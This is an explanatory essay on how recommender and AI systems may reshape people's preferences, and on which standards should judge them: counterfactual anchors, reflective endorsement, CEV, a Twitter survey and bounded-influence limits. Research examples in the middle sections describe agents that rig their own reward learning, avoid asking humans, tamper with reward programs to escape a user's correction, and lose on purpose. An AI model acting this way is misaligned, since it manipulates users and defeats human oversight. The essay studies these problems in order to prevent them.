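EU_θ is the total expected reward by the standards of θ. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that passes this test *unambiguously desirable*. Doing nothing always passes, so they add that the system should not choose a policy if another passing policy is better by some standards and worse by none.

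In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor of either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would later be glad of it. All the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may persuade Taylor of either career but may not do nothing. The test permits good influence, which constrained real-time reward would forbid, and it never requires comparing scores between selves.

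The idea builds on the debate about *nudges*, attempts by governments and other institutions to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, because it might also change her judgement. He proposed asking whether she approves of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to a long series of actions and to every self the person might become.

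The test blocks many policies because it gives a person a veto in every state that some policy could produce, including states that only manipulation would bring about. For Bob and Derek, only inaction passes. On the video service, a recommender that helped viewers find better titles within their chosen genre might pass. One that also drew them towards true crime would fail if a viewer who didn't share the taste would count the extra evenings as a loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, the developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for conspiracy theories, but less so for a personal trainer, because a client could veto the training whenever they felt tired.

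Pettigrew's less restrictive proposal is that people making decisions about their own lives take a weighted average of what their different selves want. A service could do the same with the tastes behind the 20%, 26% and 30%. The weights are hard to justify, though, and a system that could influence the people who set them would have a new way to improve its score. Kanwal and Tran would constrain a system's influence instead of picking a set of preferences for it to satisfy. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. Their approach avoids treating inaction as the only safe choice, but engineers would have to define each of those conditions before applying it.

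### How a system can rig what it learns

So far, the system has known what each self wants, but in practice it has to find out. A system that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and accepts whatever the parent says. The child stands for an AI agent, a program that acts to collect reward. Being a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, while being a doctor is hard and earns 1 if medicine is the right goal.

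If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Now suppose the child also loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the goal.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is the goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if medicine is the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child learns | Banking | Medicine |
| Reward the child collects | 9 | 1 |

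Asking the mother is worse by both standards, but the child does it anyway because it scores 9 points instead of 1. The child accepts a certain loss of one point to get the goal that is easier to achieve. Similarly, a recommender could accept less engagement now, judged by either old or new tastes, if showing viewers a lot of true crime led them to reveal a taste that was easier to satisfy.

To define the problem in general, write h for everything the agent has done and observed by the end, and E[R | h] for the reward function it expects to be right after that history. The average over all histories under a policy π is

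Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h]

A learning process is *riggable* if this average depends on π, so that the agent can steer what it expects to learn. Ordinary learning isn't riggable. A doctor who orders a test may find out which disease a patient has, but ordering it doesn't make the milder disease more likely.

Riggable agents can also avoid learning. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues had both parents answer "doctor", and let the agent give each career equal weight until it asked. A trained agent avoided both parents and took the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 by its own uncertain standard and −0.1 by the correct one. A company would be making a similar calculation if it never surveyed its viewers because it suspected they regretted the evenings they spent watching.

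An agent that can't shift the average can still manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn a reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the reward when the other side wins. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

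### What she would have said without the system

Armstrong and colleagues give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect that goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put an easy one inside. The uninfluenceable version is to tell it to pursue the goal the envelope *would have contained* in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note inside, but that note is no evidence of what someone else would have written.

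In general, the designers pick a default policy π and ask what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed it:

P(R is the goal, in world μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The sum runs over every history h that could have occurred. On the video service, the default could be the holdout's feed. The recommender would then optimize for the taste that a viewer's choices would have revealed on that feed. For viewers as a group, this is the taste reflected in the 26% figure.

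*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows how this changes an agent's incentives. In one example, an agent meant to collect diamonds starts with a faulty reward program that rewards rocks. A user will correct the fault if the agent comes near. An ordinary agent can do better by altering its reward program to reward both. For a counterfactual agent, the designers choose a default policy of going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the program under that policy, so it collects diamonds and has nothing to gain from tampering or avoiding the user.

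The agent still has a reason to find out more about what the user would have said. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might do it by interrogating people forcefully. The method also protects only the goal, so Derek's assistant would still turn him into an unhappy poet even if it learned his ambition from an envelope it couldn't touch.

### After years of use

The main objection to all counterfactual anchors is that nobody can know what people would have preferred without the system, especially once they have used it for a long time. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can estimate the counterfactual answer if the causes behind people's feedback are stable, can be learned from data, and work the same way with and without the agent's influence. A holdout group gives reasonable evidence about a viewer who joined last January. But if a viewer joined at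 15 and is now 30, her counterfactual self might have different friends and a different job, and it is hard to say what she would watch.

Training doesn't require an accurate estimate of each viewer's counterfactual preferences. Engineers want to know whether a policy gains by changing people, and they can judge that from averages over many similar viewers, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. They can also ask about a shorter period, such as what a long-standing viewer would want if the service had shown her the holdout's feed for the past year. A holdout drawn from existing users can answer that question, but the question leaves out how the service affected her in the first fourteen years.

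Even a perfectly known counterfactual preference can be out of date. Suppose months of true crime give a viewer nightmares, and she tells the service to stop showing her violent titles. On the holdout's feed, she would have had no nightmares and made no complaint. A recommender that used only her counterfactual preferences would ignore the complaint because its own behaviour had caused it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may disregard a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Protection against manipulation therefore reduces people's ability to correct the system.

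Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent plans as if its learning process will never change, so it gains nothing by preventing people from changing it. If the counterfactual goal starts to cause trouble, the user can switch to a process that follows current instructions. This switch gives authority back to present preferences, whatever formed them, so both the viewer with nightmares and a viewer whom the feed had made into an enthusiast could then get what they want.

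Another possibility is to reset the anchor regularly, for example by using each December's taste as the starting point for the following year. This keeps the anchor recent. But if the recommender added 4 points of lasting change every year, after five years the anchor would include 20 points of the service's own influence. A system that planned beyond the next reset would also have an incentive to change viewers' tastes before it happened.

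It may be better to use different figures for different decisions. Viewers' present taste, the 30%, is a natural guide to what the service should show them tonight, since they are the people who will be watching. The 26% is more suitable for deciding what to reward the recommender for, because it gives the recommender no credit for the 4 points it added. The path-specific objective already separates the two decisions in roughly this way.

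Using two figures works well for a viewer who has discovered a genre she loves. For the viewer who deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, the 30% includes the habit she is trying to break, and serving her present taste would make that harder. The 26% might suit her better, but only because she rejects the change, and none of the four figures measures whether she does.

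## Anchoring to what people would endorse on reflection

A viewer who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday has a taste for it that she rejects on reflection. A service could instead follow her *reflective preference*, meaning what she would endorse after adequate information and thought. A change in her preferences would then count as genuine if it survived reflection, whatever caused it. A pupil's love of prime numbers would probably survive, even if a tutoring program produced it. A job-seeker's resignation to poverty might not survive, even though no AI system was involved.

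Christman's historical test also relies on reflection, but there a person judges how her trait developed. When anchoring to reflective endorsement, she can set that history aside and consider whether she still wants the trait once she knows the facts. In the language of dynamic-reward processes, her informed standards become the privileged θ*. Someone still has to decide how much information is adequate and who supplies it.

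### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt noticed that several kinds of psychotherapy work partly by confronting patients with facts. According to Sennett in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt concluded that facts and logic can change what people want, so people can criticize a desire by checking whether it would survive exposure to both. Brandt calls desires that would survive rational and all others irrational, and he proposes to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

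The check is to present the relevant information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt excludes anything else that might sway the person, such as someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or an artificially induced mood. Each evening, the true-crime viewer might read a record of how late she stayed up after earlier episodes and how tired she was the next day. The celebrity bedtime clips on the Chinese video platform would break Brandt's rules even if everything in them was true, because they rely on prestige.

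Facts do sometimes change preferences. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences.

But some desires don't respond to facts. Brandt accepts that a desire counts as rational if a person learned it too firmly in childhood to lose it. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and still can't stop, would then have a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Without this category, a recommender could make a taste "rational" by instilling it so deeply that no information would change it.

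### Advice from a better-informed self

In his 1986 essay on moral realism, the philosopher Peter Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the result A+. A+'s own wants are a poor guide for A because their situations differ. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times, though her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find herself in A's place.

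Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want him to want clear fluids. Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that the informed advice merely reflects those facts. If so, manipulating the adviser could make the advice wrong but wouldn't change what is good for Lonnie.

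Those facts include a person's existing tastes, however she came by them, and her ability to acquire new ones. If a year of recommendations has given a viewer a taste for true crime, her informed self has to take that taste into account. Her informed self might want her to enjoy an episode tonight but lose the taste by next year. A service that asks only about tonight would miss the second wish.

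### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies a similar idea to an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The AI's task would be to work out what humanity would want under four conditions:

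- *If people knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would see a simpler one after another week's thought.
- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow. Without the hatred he would be horrified by the idea, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
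- *If they had grown up farther together.* People's values develop through living and arguing with others, so the AI should not predict what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. It would use the result as a starting point to work out what kind of system people would want instead, and that system might not extrapolate anything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds self-knowledge and better self-control to the conditions, which would help the viewer who keeps reinstalling the app.

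Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation of a person's wishes less trustworthy. *Spread* means nobody can predict what she would want. *Muddle* means her wishes contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. He thinks nobody in everyday life should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree.

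He also suggests that a distant future self should have more power to stop something than to demand it. He had second thoughts about building this rule into the AI's starting design, but it suits a recommender. A prediction that a viewer will regret her late nights is a fair reason to stop autoplaying the next episode, but a prediction that fifty hours of a genre she now dislikes would make her love it is a much weaker reason to fill her feed with it.

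### No single informed standpoint

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. According to a summary by Muehlhauser and crazy88, one difficulty is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible informed selves. The self extrapolated from her outlook in January may disagree with the one extrapolated from her outlook in December, and choosing between them brings back the problem that reflection was supposed to solve.

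Another objection concerns experience. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To avoid this bias, an informed self might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from outside may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might be so used to perfection that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead.

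Connie Rosati makes a related argument, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

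Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer some of this with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They replace the single adviser who has lived every life with many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. This means no member needs amnesia. But somebody has to choose the members, and if most paths lead to madness, a random selection would give the mad a majority. A recommender system can also skew the parliament, because making more of a viewer's possible futures end in a love of true crime gives true crime more seats.

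In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. He would think taking heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his current values to judge possible futures, including how much it matters that new desires get satisfied. This avoids the heroin problem but moves closer to optimizing for initial reward, so a person who has never cared for opera might never get the chance to start.

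A more modest reply is to require less information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends *informed* preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. He gives up *ideal* preferences, which require complete information and unlimited powers of thought. How much information people need may vary with the choice. Norlin likewise points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to a theory that requires only what a person is capable of knowing. A video service could meet a standard like this, because a viewer can learn how true crime affects her sleep without living every possible life.

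The theories Sobel and Rosati criticize are also about what *makes* something good for a person, and such a theory has to be right in every case. Muehlhauser and crazy88 treat extrapolation as a way to *find out* what is good for a person, which can be useful even if it is only roughly accurate. Finding this out approximately seems to be the right goal for a service choosing a training target.

### The informed stranger

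Rosati also objects that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, she may care no more about what her informed self wants than someone who hates chocolate cares about what a chocolate enthusiast orders.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a case where more information doesn't settle what a person should want. The person's informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. But converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's standpoint.

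Shemmer reports that Rosati has doubts about her own objection and allows that the informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers her by counting people's personal ideals as part of what motivates them, so the blunt friend might care about the advice if she wanted to be a kinder person. Shemmer adds that the adviser must be able to justify her advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He thinks the resulting theory still falls short of the ordinary idea of well-being.

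Shemmer's condition would be a useful rule for a recommender, whatever its merits as a theory. A company would have to defend a change in its viewers with reasons that a trusted outsider could assess without first undergoing the change. It could not defend the change by pointing out that the viewers were glad of it afterwards.

### When the system helps people reflect

All these theories assume that nobody interferes with the reflection. Railton admits in a footnote that real reflection isn't like that, because giving someone the information and abilities of an ideal adviser may alter the preferences under study, and so may merely asking her to think about them. He calls for caution and for a theory of how large the disturbance is, but he doesn't regard the problem as grounds for scepticism.

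The disturbance could now be much larger, because people can reflect with an AI system's help. Suppose a viewer asks the video service's assistant whether she watches too much true crime. It supplies the facts, suggests considerations on both sides, and helps her put her conclusion into words. In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right. If the assistant reassures the viewer in the same way, she will endorse her taste because of the company whose influence her reflection was meant to test.

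The feed can also change what she believes before she starts to reflect. A year of true crime may have left her with a false idea of how common murder is, or made late nights seem normal. Her reasoning could then be flawless but still start from assumptions she picked up from the feed.

The service could measure part of this with an experiment. It randomly assigns some exposed and some holdout viewers to reflect with material from an independent source, some to reflect with its own assistant, and some not to reflect at all. Everyone then chooses titles for the coming month from the same neutral list. Choosing ahead of time gives less room to the impulse of the moment. Suppose true crime makes up these shares of the choices:

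| | No reflection | Independent material | The service's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout viewers | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Exposed viewers | 30% | 28% | 32% |
| Gap | 4 points | 1 point | 1 point |

Agreement after reflection is poor evidence that the reflection was sound. Both kinds of reflection reduce the gap to 1 point, but the assistant did so by making everyone keener on true crime. An analyst who looked only at the gap would miss this and conclude that both kinds had removed the recommender's influence equally well. The 4-point difference between the last two columns is a sign of trouble, since chance alone decided which help each viewer got, but it doesn't show which source was at fault. The assistant may have pushed true crime, or the independent material may have left out some excellent series. Somebody would have to read what each told the viewers to find out.

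If the independent material was sound, the 2-point fall among exposed viewers suggests that about half of the lasting change was a taste they did not want to keep. The 1-point rise among holdout viewers would then mean that part of what the recommender had taught people was something others also came to want once they knew more. The remaining 1-point gap between the groups is hard to classify. Exposed viewers may have learned something from a year of watching that no description can convey, as Sobel's argument suggests, or their taste may have become too firm for facts to change, like the desires that trouble Sennett.

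### Keeping the reflection independent

The independent material in that experiment is one remedy. Its main drawback is that someone who reflects without an AI system may miss arguments and make mistakes that a good assistant would have caught. The company also holds some of the relevant facts, such as how often the service promoted true crime to her. It could release those facts to an outside body and let that body explain them.

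Consulting several advisers helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three advisers has a 20% chance of misleading a viewer. If their errors are unrelated, at least two of them will mislead her only 10.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the figure stays at 20%. Three chatbots that learned from similar text and user ratings may nearly always err together, and three chat windows running the same model certainly do. A mixture of sources, such as a chatbot, a friend and a printed guide, would probably do better. The service could also assign advisers at random and publish how much their clients' conclusions differ.

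A viewer could instead write down in January, before the recommender has affected her, how much true crime she is willing to watch. This has the same drawback as initial reward, because she can't foresee the trial that will make her curious in March. It would be safer to record *how* her tastes are allowed to change. She might welcome new genres but reject any taste she acquired because the app kept starting the next episode.

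A preference about how one's preferences may change is a *meta-preference*. One clause in Yudkowsky's definition gives such preferences priority: before predicting what Fred would want, the AI determines which of his desires he would want it to take into account. Meta-preferences can shift too. After a year of episodes playing automatically, the viewer may no longer mind them. She can see from her January record that her standard has changed along with her taste, and so consider both, though the record can't show that her new attitude is wrong.

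### What people say they want from Twitter

Real feeds have not yet come close to this kind of reflection. A much simpler substitute is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each user's page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown her. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts she followed. They then showed her all the tweets in random order and asked how each one made her feel and whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

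Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

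The researchers then simulated a third timeline by scoring each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and keeping the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. This timeline was less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, and it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards their opponents as before. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timelines in how readers felt about either side. The drop in opponents' tweets may be partly due to the small pool, since readers might welcome civil tweets from opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. When the researchers broke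 ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side.

They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences *reduced* how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's political side may be more deliberate than favouring one's race or religion. If so, better reflection wouldn't remove the political preference, and a feed could match people's considered preferences while still narrowing the political views they see.

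The survey answers are weak evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. Participants learned nothing new before answering, and may have tired from answering many questions about some twenty tweets. They judged each tweet separately, but someone can want to hear from her opponents in general without liking any particular tweet of theirs. They already used Twitter, so its recommendations may have influenced their answers. Nobody used the simulated timeline, so the study can't show whether people would have been glad of it after a month.

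A service can't ask users about every item, and Milli and colleagues describe several attempts to infer considered judgements from behaviour instead. One method learns from passive signals, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that they agree with and predict what users say they want. A later one, by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), uses the times when people return to a platform, on the view that clicks often reflect impulse while a decision to return reflects lasting value. This improves on counting clicks, but people also return out of habit, so the viewer who reinstalls the app every Monday would be counted among its most satisfied users.

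### Limiting the influence

Kanwal and Tran make reflection one safeguard among several. Their system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy a set of meta-preferences. One is that the system should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Another is that she should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.

The last condition has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would approve of his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran's rule of *bounded influence* helps here, because it limits how far the system may move the person whose approval counts. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The gap between them at step t is

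Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E[θₜ | π] is the person's expected state of preference under the system, E[θₜ | π₀] is the same under the baseline, and d is a measure of distance. The rule sets two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is a budget for the whole period. In Kanwal and Tran's formula, δ_max limits the size of the gap at each step, although they present it as a limit on speed. A system could reach the maximum in a week and stay there. Limiting how quickly the gap grows would require a further condition, such as Δ(t) − Δ(t−1) ≤ r.

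### A cap for the 4 points

Suppose the service measures the gap at the end of each month. The 4 points of lasting change could build up evenly over the year, or they could all appear in the first month and remain.

| | Even growth | All in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Sum of the twelve monthly gaps | 26 | 48 |
| Largest rise in one month | ⅓ point | 4 points |

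If δ_max is 3 points, both versions break the rule, though the even growth doesn't do so until the tenth month. A budget of 30 allows the even growth and forbids the sudden change, and so does a speed limit of half a point a month. But if the taste persists through a second year, it adds another 48 to the budget's sum, even if the recommender causes no further change. A lasting shift will eventually use up any fixed budget, so the budget has to apply to a stated period.

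To apply these limits, the service needs a holdout for the baseline and a feed swap to separate the 4 points from the 5 that come from the feed. It should also test how much of the 4 is taste and how much is habit, knowledge or trust. With 15,100 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap was about 1 point, so a measured 3.5 would not clearly exceed a limit of 3. Repeating the swap every month with new exposed viewers would involve about 181,000 of them a year. Even then, changes in opposite directions could cancel out and keep the average under the limit.

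The limits apply to welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. Kanwal and Tran soften this through their choice of baseline. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor, so the program may inspire her as much as a good teacher would. The video service might instead exempt changes that survive independent reflection. In the invented experiment, that would exempt the 1 point that holdout viewers also came to want and leave 3 points subject to the cap. But this exemption would give the company a strong reason to influence the reflection, so someone else would have to run it.

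Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits, baseline or measure of distance, and say that choosing them involves value judgements as well as facts. They also say requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, which suggests a tighter cap for a companion chatbot than for a weather app. A company that chose its own cap after seeing the 4 points could set it at 5. A regulator could fix a maximum in advance and have outsiders check it, but would not know how much change any particular viewer wants.

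Viewers could choose lower limits for themselves when they sign up, before the recommender can influence the choice. The service couldn't check whether it stayed within one viewer's limit, because its experiments measure groups. But it could still restrict how much it personalizes that viewer's feed or how often it repeats a genre. A viewer who chose a limit of zero would in effect be asking for the feed the holdout group gets.
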